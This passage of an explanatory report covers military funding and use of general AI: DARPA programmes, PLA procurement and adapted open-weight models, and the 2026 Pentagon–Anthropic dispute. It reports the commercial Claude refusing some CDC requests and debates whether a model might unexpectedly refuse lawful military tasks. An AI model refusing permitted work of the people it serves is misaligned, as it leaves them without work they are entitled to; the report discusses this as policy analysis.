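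Siri is therefore a good example of defence money leading to a civilian product, but a poor example of it leading to AGI. Siri also does not show what would have happened without DARPA, though companies were already working on voice interfaces and some assistant would surely have reached phones eventually. DARPA paid hundreds of researchers to work on the combined problem several years before there was an obvious market for it.

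### BICA and later attempts

In 2005 DARPA opened a more ambitious programme, Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). DARPA asked teams to design whole minds based on what neuroscientists and psychologists knew about the brain. The first phase lasted about a year and paid for designs. In the second phase, due to start in 2007, the teams would have built agents that learned and acted in a virtual world. DARPA cancelled that phase, reportedly because it seemed too ambitious.

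That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DARPA exists to fund ambitious research and PAL was ambitious too. PAL also had a familiar task, a yearly test and military users who might want the result, whereas a simulated brain that learned like a child would have been much harder to justify to senior officers. The researchers kept the name for a scientific society and a series of conferences, and some continued developing their architectures with other funding.

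DARPA continued to fund machine reasoning under plainer descriptions. In *Machine Intelligence*, a budget sheet for fiscal 2011, it requested $44.7 million for systems that could extract information from data and experience, derive new knowledge from it and answer questions. The agency classed this as applied research (category 6.2), although the aim was about as broad as any in ONR's basic-research programmes. DARPA also continued to fund battle management. *Beyond Chess*, from USC's Information Sciences Institute, describes Deep Green, a programme led by an Army colonel, John Surdu, to help commanders anticipate an enemy's moves. The institute's share of the funding was $5.9 million.

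Two newer programmes reflect how far private companies have taken over building general-purpose AI. AI Quantified, for which DARPA sought proposals in 2024, looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. For example, an officer who wants to plan supply routes with a commercial model needs to know how often it will fail on roads that were not in its training data, and she cannot learn this from a good average benchmark score. Exponentiating Mathematics, launched in 2025, is closer to the old ambition, as it aims to speed up pure mathematics with an AI "co-author" that can break problems into parts and help prove the results.

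### Who controlled the work?

DARPA had the most influence when it chose the tasks and the customers. Cooper's applications determined which capabilities researchers had to demonstrate, and Navy officers at Pearl Harbor kept sending FRESH back for changes. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, went further and made funding for many projects conditional on a military service setting aside its own money to continue them.

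DARPA could not make discoveries happen on schedule, and computer vision remained too weak for the Army's vehicle. Frequent changes of leadership made things worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long.

The researchers sometimes had even less control, because they could not see how the military was using their work. Carnegie Mellon built another battle-management system, the Combat Action Team, for the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. Its researchers did not have security clearances and did not want them, so they developed the system with made-up data. About twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, which added the real information and removed it before returning the system. Even if they answered honestly, these researchers could have given an interviewer only a very incomplete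 account of what the Navy did with their software.

DARPA did not keep PAL's results to itself, largely by choice. It had announced the programme as useful to business and universities as well as the armed forces, so a commercial product like Siri fit its stated purpose. However, DARPA had no say over what Apple did with Siri, nor did SRI over what the Army did with its command post.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history in the early 1990s, then argued with their university over whether it could reject the manuscript. Howard Frank, a new office director, worried that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. DARPA's support ran out before the work was finished. The historians never got full access to the files, and found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. They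 saw little sign of a cover-up; officials mostly could not understand why anyone would want the records.

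## Chinese general-intelligence research and the People's Liberation Army

Outsiders often can't tell whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has paid for Chinese research on general intelligence. Roland and Shiman struggled to get DARPA's files, but they knew that DARPA had paid for the work they were studying. The 2020 survey counted nine projects with military ties, including two Chinese projects that were both tied to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, a PLA research body.

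### A brain institute and a paper on vision

The China Brain Project is a national neuroscience programme. Muming Poo, a neuroscientist who helped plan it, described its goals in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Catching up in Neuroscience Research* (2018) as understanding the brain, meeting urgent health needs and developing new technology. Fitzgerald and colleagues included the project in their AGI survey because Poo, whom they quote, also expected brain research to help build "stronger and more general machine intelligence".

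The evidence cited for the military tie was a 2018 news article, also published in Scientific American as *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center*, about the Chinese Institute for Brain Research. The city of Beijing and seven research organisations set up the institute that March. The partners included the military academy, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two leading universities. Luo Minmin, a co-director, planned to support work on gene sequencing, genome editing and better ways to record the activity of neurons. The city government provided the first 180 million yuan ($29 million) for hiring researchers. Luo called the institute a "docking site" for the China Brain Project, which the government had not yet formally launched.

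The military medical academy was a partner in an institute that expected to work with the project, a looser tie than partnership with the project itself. BioTecNika's *China Brain Project* (2018) adds that the institute would not be part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the survey lists as the project's lead institution. Neither article describes the military academy paying for research, choosing topics or expecting a product. A military medical academy also has ordinary reasons to study the brain, since soldiers suffer head injuries and trauma.

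The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence (RCBII), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, hopes to reach human-level AI by imitating the brain. Its tie to the People's Liberation Army is a co-authored paper about the first stages of vision, *Efficient coding matters in the organization of the early visual system* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2018). Efficient coding is the idea that the nervous system wastes little capacity on redundant signals. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, for example, so a cell that responds to differences conveys more than one that registers every point separately. Better machine vision could have military uses as well as civilian ones, such as in phone cameras.

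In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the academy and 11 of its institutes, saying that they used biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims groundless and said that China's biotechnology was for human well-being. The department published no evidence linking such weapons to the Beijing institute or to RCBII. The claim, if true, is a reason to examine the academy's partners more closely, but it isn't evidence of what they worked on with the academy.

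No public record shows military money going to either project, not even a basic-research grant, which is the lowest level of military connection. On this evidence, their military ties are weaker than those of ACT-R or Soar.

### What military-civil fusion requires

Military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of bringing civilian science and industry closer to the armed forces, is one reason to take a weak military tie more seriously in China. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced its present form in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence agenda. Under Xi, civilian laboratories and companies are supposed to pass technology to the PLA and compete with the old state suppliers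 for its contracts. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their aims seem unchanged.

The policy seems to work mainly through incentives. A company that completes a small public contract may be invited to bid for secret ones, and military sales can be more profitable than civilian ones. Registered suppliers also get subsidies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also lists tax incentives.

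Other laws let the state compel cooperation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after it has ordered mobilisation. A Chinese laboratory would therefore probably be in a weak position to refuse the PLA, even if no official mentioned military-civil fusion.

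Analysts disagree about how far the policy reaches. In 2020 the US State Department described it as a systematic reorganisation of Chinese science so that new inventions would serve both the economy and the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that American officials were treating the policy's goals as if China had already achieved them. China's foreign ministry says that combining military and civilian development is normal international practice and that the United States does it too. The history of ONR and DARPA largely supports the ministry on that point, although American agencies have left a much fuller public record of whom they paid.

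### What the procurement records show

McFaul and his co-authors work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises US policymakers. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. "AI-related" was a broad category, including language models, driverless vehicles, virtual reality and logistics systems.

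The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won contracts. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations with at least two contracts more closely. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts in total. But 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with established defence ties.

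Both sides of the argument can use these figures. Many private companies want the PLA's business, and competition among thousands of bidders looks more like a market than conscription. But the average nontraditional vendor won only about three contracts in two years, and the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that state a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Some "nontraditional" vendors almost certainly have unreported state ties. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused any of this, and data on willing bidders cannot show what happens to a company that refuses.

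The PLA is buying more AI. It published 1,249 AI contract notices from May to December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (the study reports 16%). An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but the two studies' methods differ too much to show a longer trend. Neither study covers secret contracts.

Requests for proposals give a better idea of what the PLA wants the technology for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of them from 2023 and 2024. CSET reports that some were for systems to support tactical decisions such as targeting, and others for systems that draw on public data to support strategic decisions. According to The Decoder, many requests set short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting cheaply with existing technology. A request shows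 only that a unit wanted a product, and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the product worked.

China's official position is more restrained. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The first principle is hard to reconcile with the PLA's stated aim of overtaking the US military, though American officials talk just as openly about superiority. A program that recommends targets to an officer is compatible with the second, at least if the officer has time to reject its recommendations.

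### Is China trying to build AGI?

Hannas and colleagues, also at CSET, used Chinese-language sources, which the 2020 survey had not searched. Their 2022 study described some 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. The survey had found five Chinese projects, but the two studies counted different things. Hannas and colleagues thought the term AGI was too closely tied to human intelligence, so they looked for "general AI", software that can cope with unfamiliar situations whether or not it resembles a person. They chose organisations for their professional standing, published work and declared intentions, and left the military consequences to other studies.

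A later study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, compared China's declared intentions with scientific papers published from 2018 to 2022. The researchers listed obstacles to AGI, searched for papers about them, had experts pick out the relevant ones and used details from those papers to search again. Most Chinese papers were about routine applications, but CSET also found a significant body of work on possible steps towards AGI and concluded that China's claims to be pursuing it were genuine.

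This method is good at finding such research but poor at measuring its share of the whole, because each round of searching looks for papers like those already chosen. It also doesn't show why people wrote the papers. For example, an engineer might study common sense to stop a warehouse robot from stacking boxes on fragile goods.

Sources conflict on whether AGI is a goal of the Chinese state. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes the move towards broadly capable AI as state policy. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that China has not officially made AGI a national goal, although the idea appeared in the 2017 national AI plan and the Politburo discussed it in April 2023. The two sources may mean different things by policy, since the government can fund an AGI institute without making AGI an official national goal.

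The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with state backing and openly aims at AGI, according to CSET. BIGAI has chosen not to pursue very large language models. Its director, Zhu Songchun, used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles, where ONR and DARPA grants supported part of his group's research, according to the acknowledgements in its papers. American defence money therefore probably contributed to the ideas and training behind a Chinese AGI institute. This has always been possible with open basic research, because anyone can read the papers and the researchers can move.

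Researchers from Beijing have also taken AGI work to Wuhan. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes an institute founded there in 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator", with the city as its test bed. The aim is to "optimize social interaction". This raises worries about surveillance, but it is not in itself military.

The evidence on AGI and the evidence on military buying hardly overlap. The 2017 plan comes closest to connecting them, because it calls for research towards general AI and also for civilian AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. It does not say that the research towards general AI should serve those military uses. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs RCBII, also appears in both sets of evidence, since several of its affiliates were among the PLA's leading AI suppliers. But the academy has more than 100 institutes, and a contract at one is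 weak evidence of what another is researching.

### Models that anyone can download

The PLA can use an AI laboratory's work without partnering with it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that other people can run the model on their own computers and train it further.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military use. Six researchers, some of them at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described the work in a paper that June. They took an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount. The result, called ChatBIT, was meant to answer questions and help with military intelligence. Meta had newer and better models by then. The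 paper is evidence of an applied prototype, but it does not show that any unit used it.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It couldn't do much more, because the researchers already had the weights. Within days Meta announced an exception to its terms for US national-security agencies and their contractors.

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, had also prohibited military use in the licence for its early models. In January 2025 it released a model called R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. PLA units began to ask for DeepSeek models by name. In October 2025 Reuters counted about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that specified DeepSeek models, and one that specified a rival model from Alibaba. Some of the largest contracts to build DeepSeek models into PLA systems went to 100 Trust, a private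 company from Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects. The military has barred 100 Trust from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

These contracts are good evidence that the PLA pays for systems containing DeepSeek's models, but they do not show that DeepSeek helped, because 100 Trust could download the models like anyone else. The claim that DeepSeek willingly supports Chinese military and intelligence operations comes from a senior US official who spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025 and published no evidence for it. The official also said that procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Even if that number is right, most of those mentions could come from deals that DeepSeek had no part in.

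In the American cases, someone on the project had accepted a grant or signed a contract. Meta did neither with the PLA, and a developer in its position may learn of a military use only by reading about it. People can download Soar too, but they must add nearly all the knowledge a military task requires. An open-weight model comes with most of its general knowledge, so a small team can adapt it. Asking developers whether they work with a military, as the 2020 survey in effect did, would miss this kind of connection even if every developer answered honestly.

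Publishing a model also limits what governments can do afterwards. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents to argue for restricting the supply of computing power. Computing power is more practical to restrict than a published model, because officials can still stop a shipment of chips. Sanctions on individual suppliers are harder to target because the PLA has so many suppliers, and most of those that McFaul and colleagues studied were not under US sanctions. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote that study, warned in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Washington was drawn to a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy". Applied to Chinese brain research, that approach could cut off dementia research at an institute because a military medical academy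 had helped to found it.

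## Frontier AI companies as Pentagon suppliers

For decades the Pentagon could steer research on general intelligence because it paid for so much of it. Private investors and customers now fund the strongest general-purpose models, and the Pentagon buys access to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised $141.1 billion in its six years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. That is nearly three times what the Pentagon spent on basic research in all sciences in the whole of fiscal 2022.

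In some ways this arrangement is good for the military. Stan Franklin's group worked for five years on IDA, which could interpret a few dozen kinds of email from sailors. A commercial model can interpret almost any email on the day the Navy gets access to it. But the company that built the model has already decided what the model should refuse to do, and may also want customers to promise not to use it in certain ways. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over two such promises.

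### The agreements of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administration. In July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. All four awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department.

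The Pentagon particularly wanted AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent in a supply office might read a ship's request for a pump, check the stock at several depots and draft an order for a clerk to approve. Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed. The Pentagon also wanted the companies to help predict the risks of later models "to avoid strategic surprise", according to contract language quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*.

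An agreement to develop prototypes belongs on the second rung of the ladder of military connection, although the resulting tools can belong on a higher one. The award ceilings also overstate how much money changed hands. OpenAI's award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it announced the award.

### A small customer

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million allowed under Anthropic's two-year award at an even rate, the company would have received $50 million every six months. That would have been about 4% of Anthropic's $1.16 billion revenue in the first half of 2025, just before the award, and 0.3% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

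Threatening to cancel Anthropic's Pentagon agreement gave officials little leverage, because losing the money would have had little effect on the company. A university laboratory that lost its ONR grant, by contrast, might have to stop taking doctoral students.

However, the comparison leaves out some defence revenue, because the Pentagon also got Claude through other contractors, which built it into their own products. These contractors can have much larger agreements than the AI companies do. Palantir, which develops the Pentagon's Maven software, has an agreement with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

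### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The Pentagon later added a military version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

*The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information. Such information, which includes some personnel and maintenance records, is not secret, but the government does not want it to circulate freely.

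The number of users grew quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million in early July. By late September, more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

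All these figures come from the Pentagon, which wants the platform to succeed, and they may include people who ask only one question a week. Harper (2026) reported a smaller group of heavy users in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. If the two September counts are comparable, about three-quarters of the people on the platform use it more lightly.

There is less public information about what they do with it. One documented task is writing the reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that builds tools for units on GenAI.mil and two other platforms. For cyber officers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division, the task force built an agent that cut one job from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, built with the FBI, the Coast Guard and military staff for the football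 World Cup, cut the time needed for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. None of MeriTalk's examples is for the Navy.

The evidence for these tools resembles that for FRESH, the Pacific Fleet's expert system of the 1980s. It suggests that the tools save time, but the figures come from the officer who leads the task force, and he gave no error rates. Error rates matter because a 90-second report that puts the crowd at the wrong gate is worse than a slower, accurate one. Both tools belong on the third rung, operational use, because people relied on them in their jobs.

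Even clerical use can produce sensitive results. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave the example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, all properly protected. If someone asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, the system can produce a list of weak points that no single document contained. FRESH produced a similar list for the Pacific Fleet every day, but only a small staff received it. With GenAI.mil, many people could in principle create one by accident.

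### The Marine Corps and Maven

The best-documented naval use of current AI tools is on another platform, the government-owned Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports for commanders and analysts. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that about 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August 2026. The Marine Corps also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

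Until that autumn, only certain commands could use Maven, and only on a network for secret information. A licence that began on 1 October opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network the user is allowed to access.

Situation reports tell commanders what is happening to their units, so this use is on the border between the third and fourth rungs. Maven's role in targeting is clearly on the fourth. Pentagon officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran, about one every three minutes, in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign there. They also say Maven processes around 6 million pages of text a day.

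The officials' figures show that Maven helped to find targets, but not how much it contributed to each decision, how many of the targets were wrong, or which AI models it used. Maven includes narrow AI software that recognises objects in video, as well as tools that handle text. Its record in Iran is therefore only indirect evidence about any general-purpose model inside it.

### What Claude did in military operations

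In an April 2026 order, the federal appeals court in Washington stated that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted the order.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, complained in an official memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. He later said he was referring to one executive's remark to a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, so both sides agreed that the military had used the technology this way.

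Official documents support placing Claude on the fourth rung, weapons or command use, but they do not describe what Claude did. They are consistent with Claude summarising intercepted messages for a commander or ranking targets for him.

Reports about particular operations are less certain. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera account that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support the bombing of Iran after deciding to drop Anthropic. Neither article names an official who confirmed the claim. Both claims are plausible, given what the court documents say about operations in general.

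### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already accepted a lot of military work. It held a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding on each attack.

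Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do this work dependably, and that a mistake could be terrible. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, a government agency may be able to buy location data from a commercial broker, and the purchase might be equally lawful whether an analyst or a model uses the data. But an analyst has time to follow only a few phones, while a model could follow every phone in a city and work out who meets whom.

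In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had not raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as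 essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Negotiations still continued for several days. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

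### Leverage through other companies

Hegseth's announcement gave the Pentagon leverage over Anthropic that a $200 million agreement did not. Many of Anthropic's large customers also sell to the government, and an aircraft manufacturer that had to choose between Claude and its defence contracts would quickly drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

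Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a stake in the case, and a court blocked most of the measures within a month. Revenue kept rising steeply, although it is unknown how much faster it might have grown otherwise. Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks in its October share-offering documents, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

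### The companies that took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then taken over xAI. Anthropic, the one company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, was not among them. Hegseth's January order required contracts of this kind to include "any lawful use" language, so the companies presumably accepted it.

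Planning for operations takes place on classified networks, so these agreements bring more models within reach of the fourth rung. They do not show that commanders have used the models for such planning, since a model on a classified network might be used only for routine work such as correcting the grammar of briefings.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

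| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | Temporary block, 26 March 2026 | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanent block | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

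The California case also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin blocked both, along with the designation. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first.

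The technical argument against Anthropic had largely failed by then. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see what users type into it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

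The judges in Washington applied the second law, which defines risk more broadly. It covers any person who might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling. On that reading, a company that deliberately trains a model to refuse certain tasks could pose a risk even if it means no harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

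Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic could not alter Claude after delivery, but they were concerned about what the company might train into the next version. At the hearing in May, Rao had described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had used the same point in Anthropic's favour, since it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

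The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, apparently because she thought that Anthropic did not fit even this broader definition. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that it did, evidently because a "not" is missing.)

The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws. They are harder to reconcile on the Pentagon's motives. Lin found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's public statements. The majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

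### Where the dispute stands

Going into December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. It cannot enforce the wider boycott, so an aircraft manufacturer may use Claude in its civilian business. Other federal agencies may use it too. According to Mondaq, contractors need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

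On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it would probably grant the request. That forecast has limited support, because it is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court overturned similar rulings in the government's favor.

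The break was never quite complete. In April Anthropic discussed Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, with senior White House officials. According to news reports at about that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. On 20 November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, leaving some other uses possible.

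### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials who answer to the public should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a danger even without intending sabotage. If a ship's crew relied on a model to sort incoming missiles from decoys, they might discover only during an attack that the model had learned to avoid anything that resembles autonomous killing.

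Some evidence supports this fear. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. If that is accurate, the arrangement was unworkable for a war. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions.

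In November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The terms for the Pentagon itself restricted less, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Contractors who use the ordinary commercial version face stricter terms, and he may have had those in mind.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer should be able to say what its product cannot safely do. The Navy may dislike a crane's load limit, but it would be unwise to treat the manufacturer's warning as disloyalty. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Officials had granted Anthropic's clearances and praised Claude while the same restrictions were in force, and they test each new version before approving it. Such tests could miss a hidden refusal in any company's model.

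The crane comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude might be very good at tracking Americans, and Anthropic's objection would then be moral and political. Many people will share that objection, but it is harder to defend on engineering grounds. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that Congress should write the surveillance laws. Anthropic can answer that Congress has not yet done so, and that nobody should have to sell a tool for a purpose they think is wrong.

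The Pentagon therefore has a strong case for buying from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do. Its case for the boycott was much weaker, because a manufacturer that uses Claude to answer customers' emails does not threaten a warship. The case for banning Claude from contractors' defence work falls between the two. A ban could protect military systems from unexpected refusals, but the legal reasoning behind it could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

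The restrictions were also weaker than the dispute over them might suggest. They were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so for two years it had relied on the Pentagon to comply.

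## Researchers and companies that refused military work

Anthropic refused two military uses of its models and accepted most others. Others have gone further. A small institute in Iceland takes no military money, the European Union has kept its main research programme civilian, and Google for more than six years ruled out work on weapons. Refusals like these can limit military use of a technology where the law does not, but they achieve much less if an army can find someone else to build the system.

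### AERA and the Icelandic policy

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) is one of the two projects that the 2020 survey classified as having no military ties. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University leads it in partnership with the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit. He was directing IIIM when it adopted its ethics policy in 2015.

AERA is meant to learn cause and effect from experience. According to IIIM's notes on the code, it looks for changes, builds small models of what causes them, and uses the models to predict what will happen next. When a prediction fails, AERA learns a condition under which the model does not apply. A robot arm might learn that closing its hand picks up a cube, then learn from a failure that this doesn't work if the cube is out of reach. Both air forces and factories would be interested in a program that learned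 this way reliably.

Under the policy, IIIM may not take on any project intended to injure people, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, break the law, or commit or prepare for an act of war. It also may not accept military funding or work with organisations that a military controls or explicitly sponsors, even in part.

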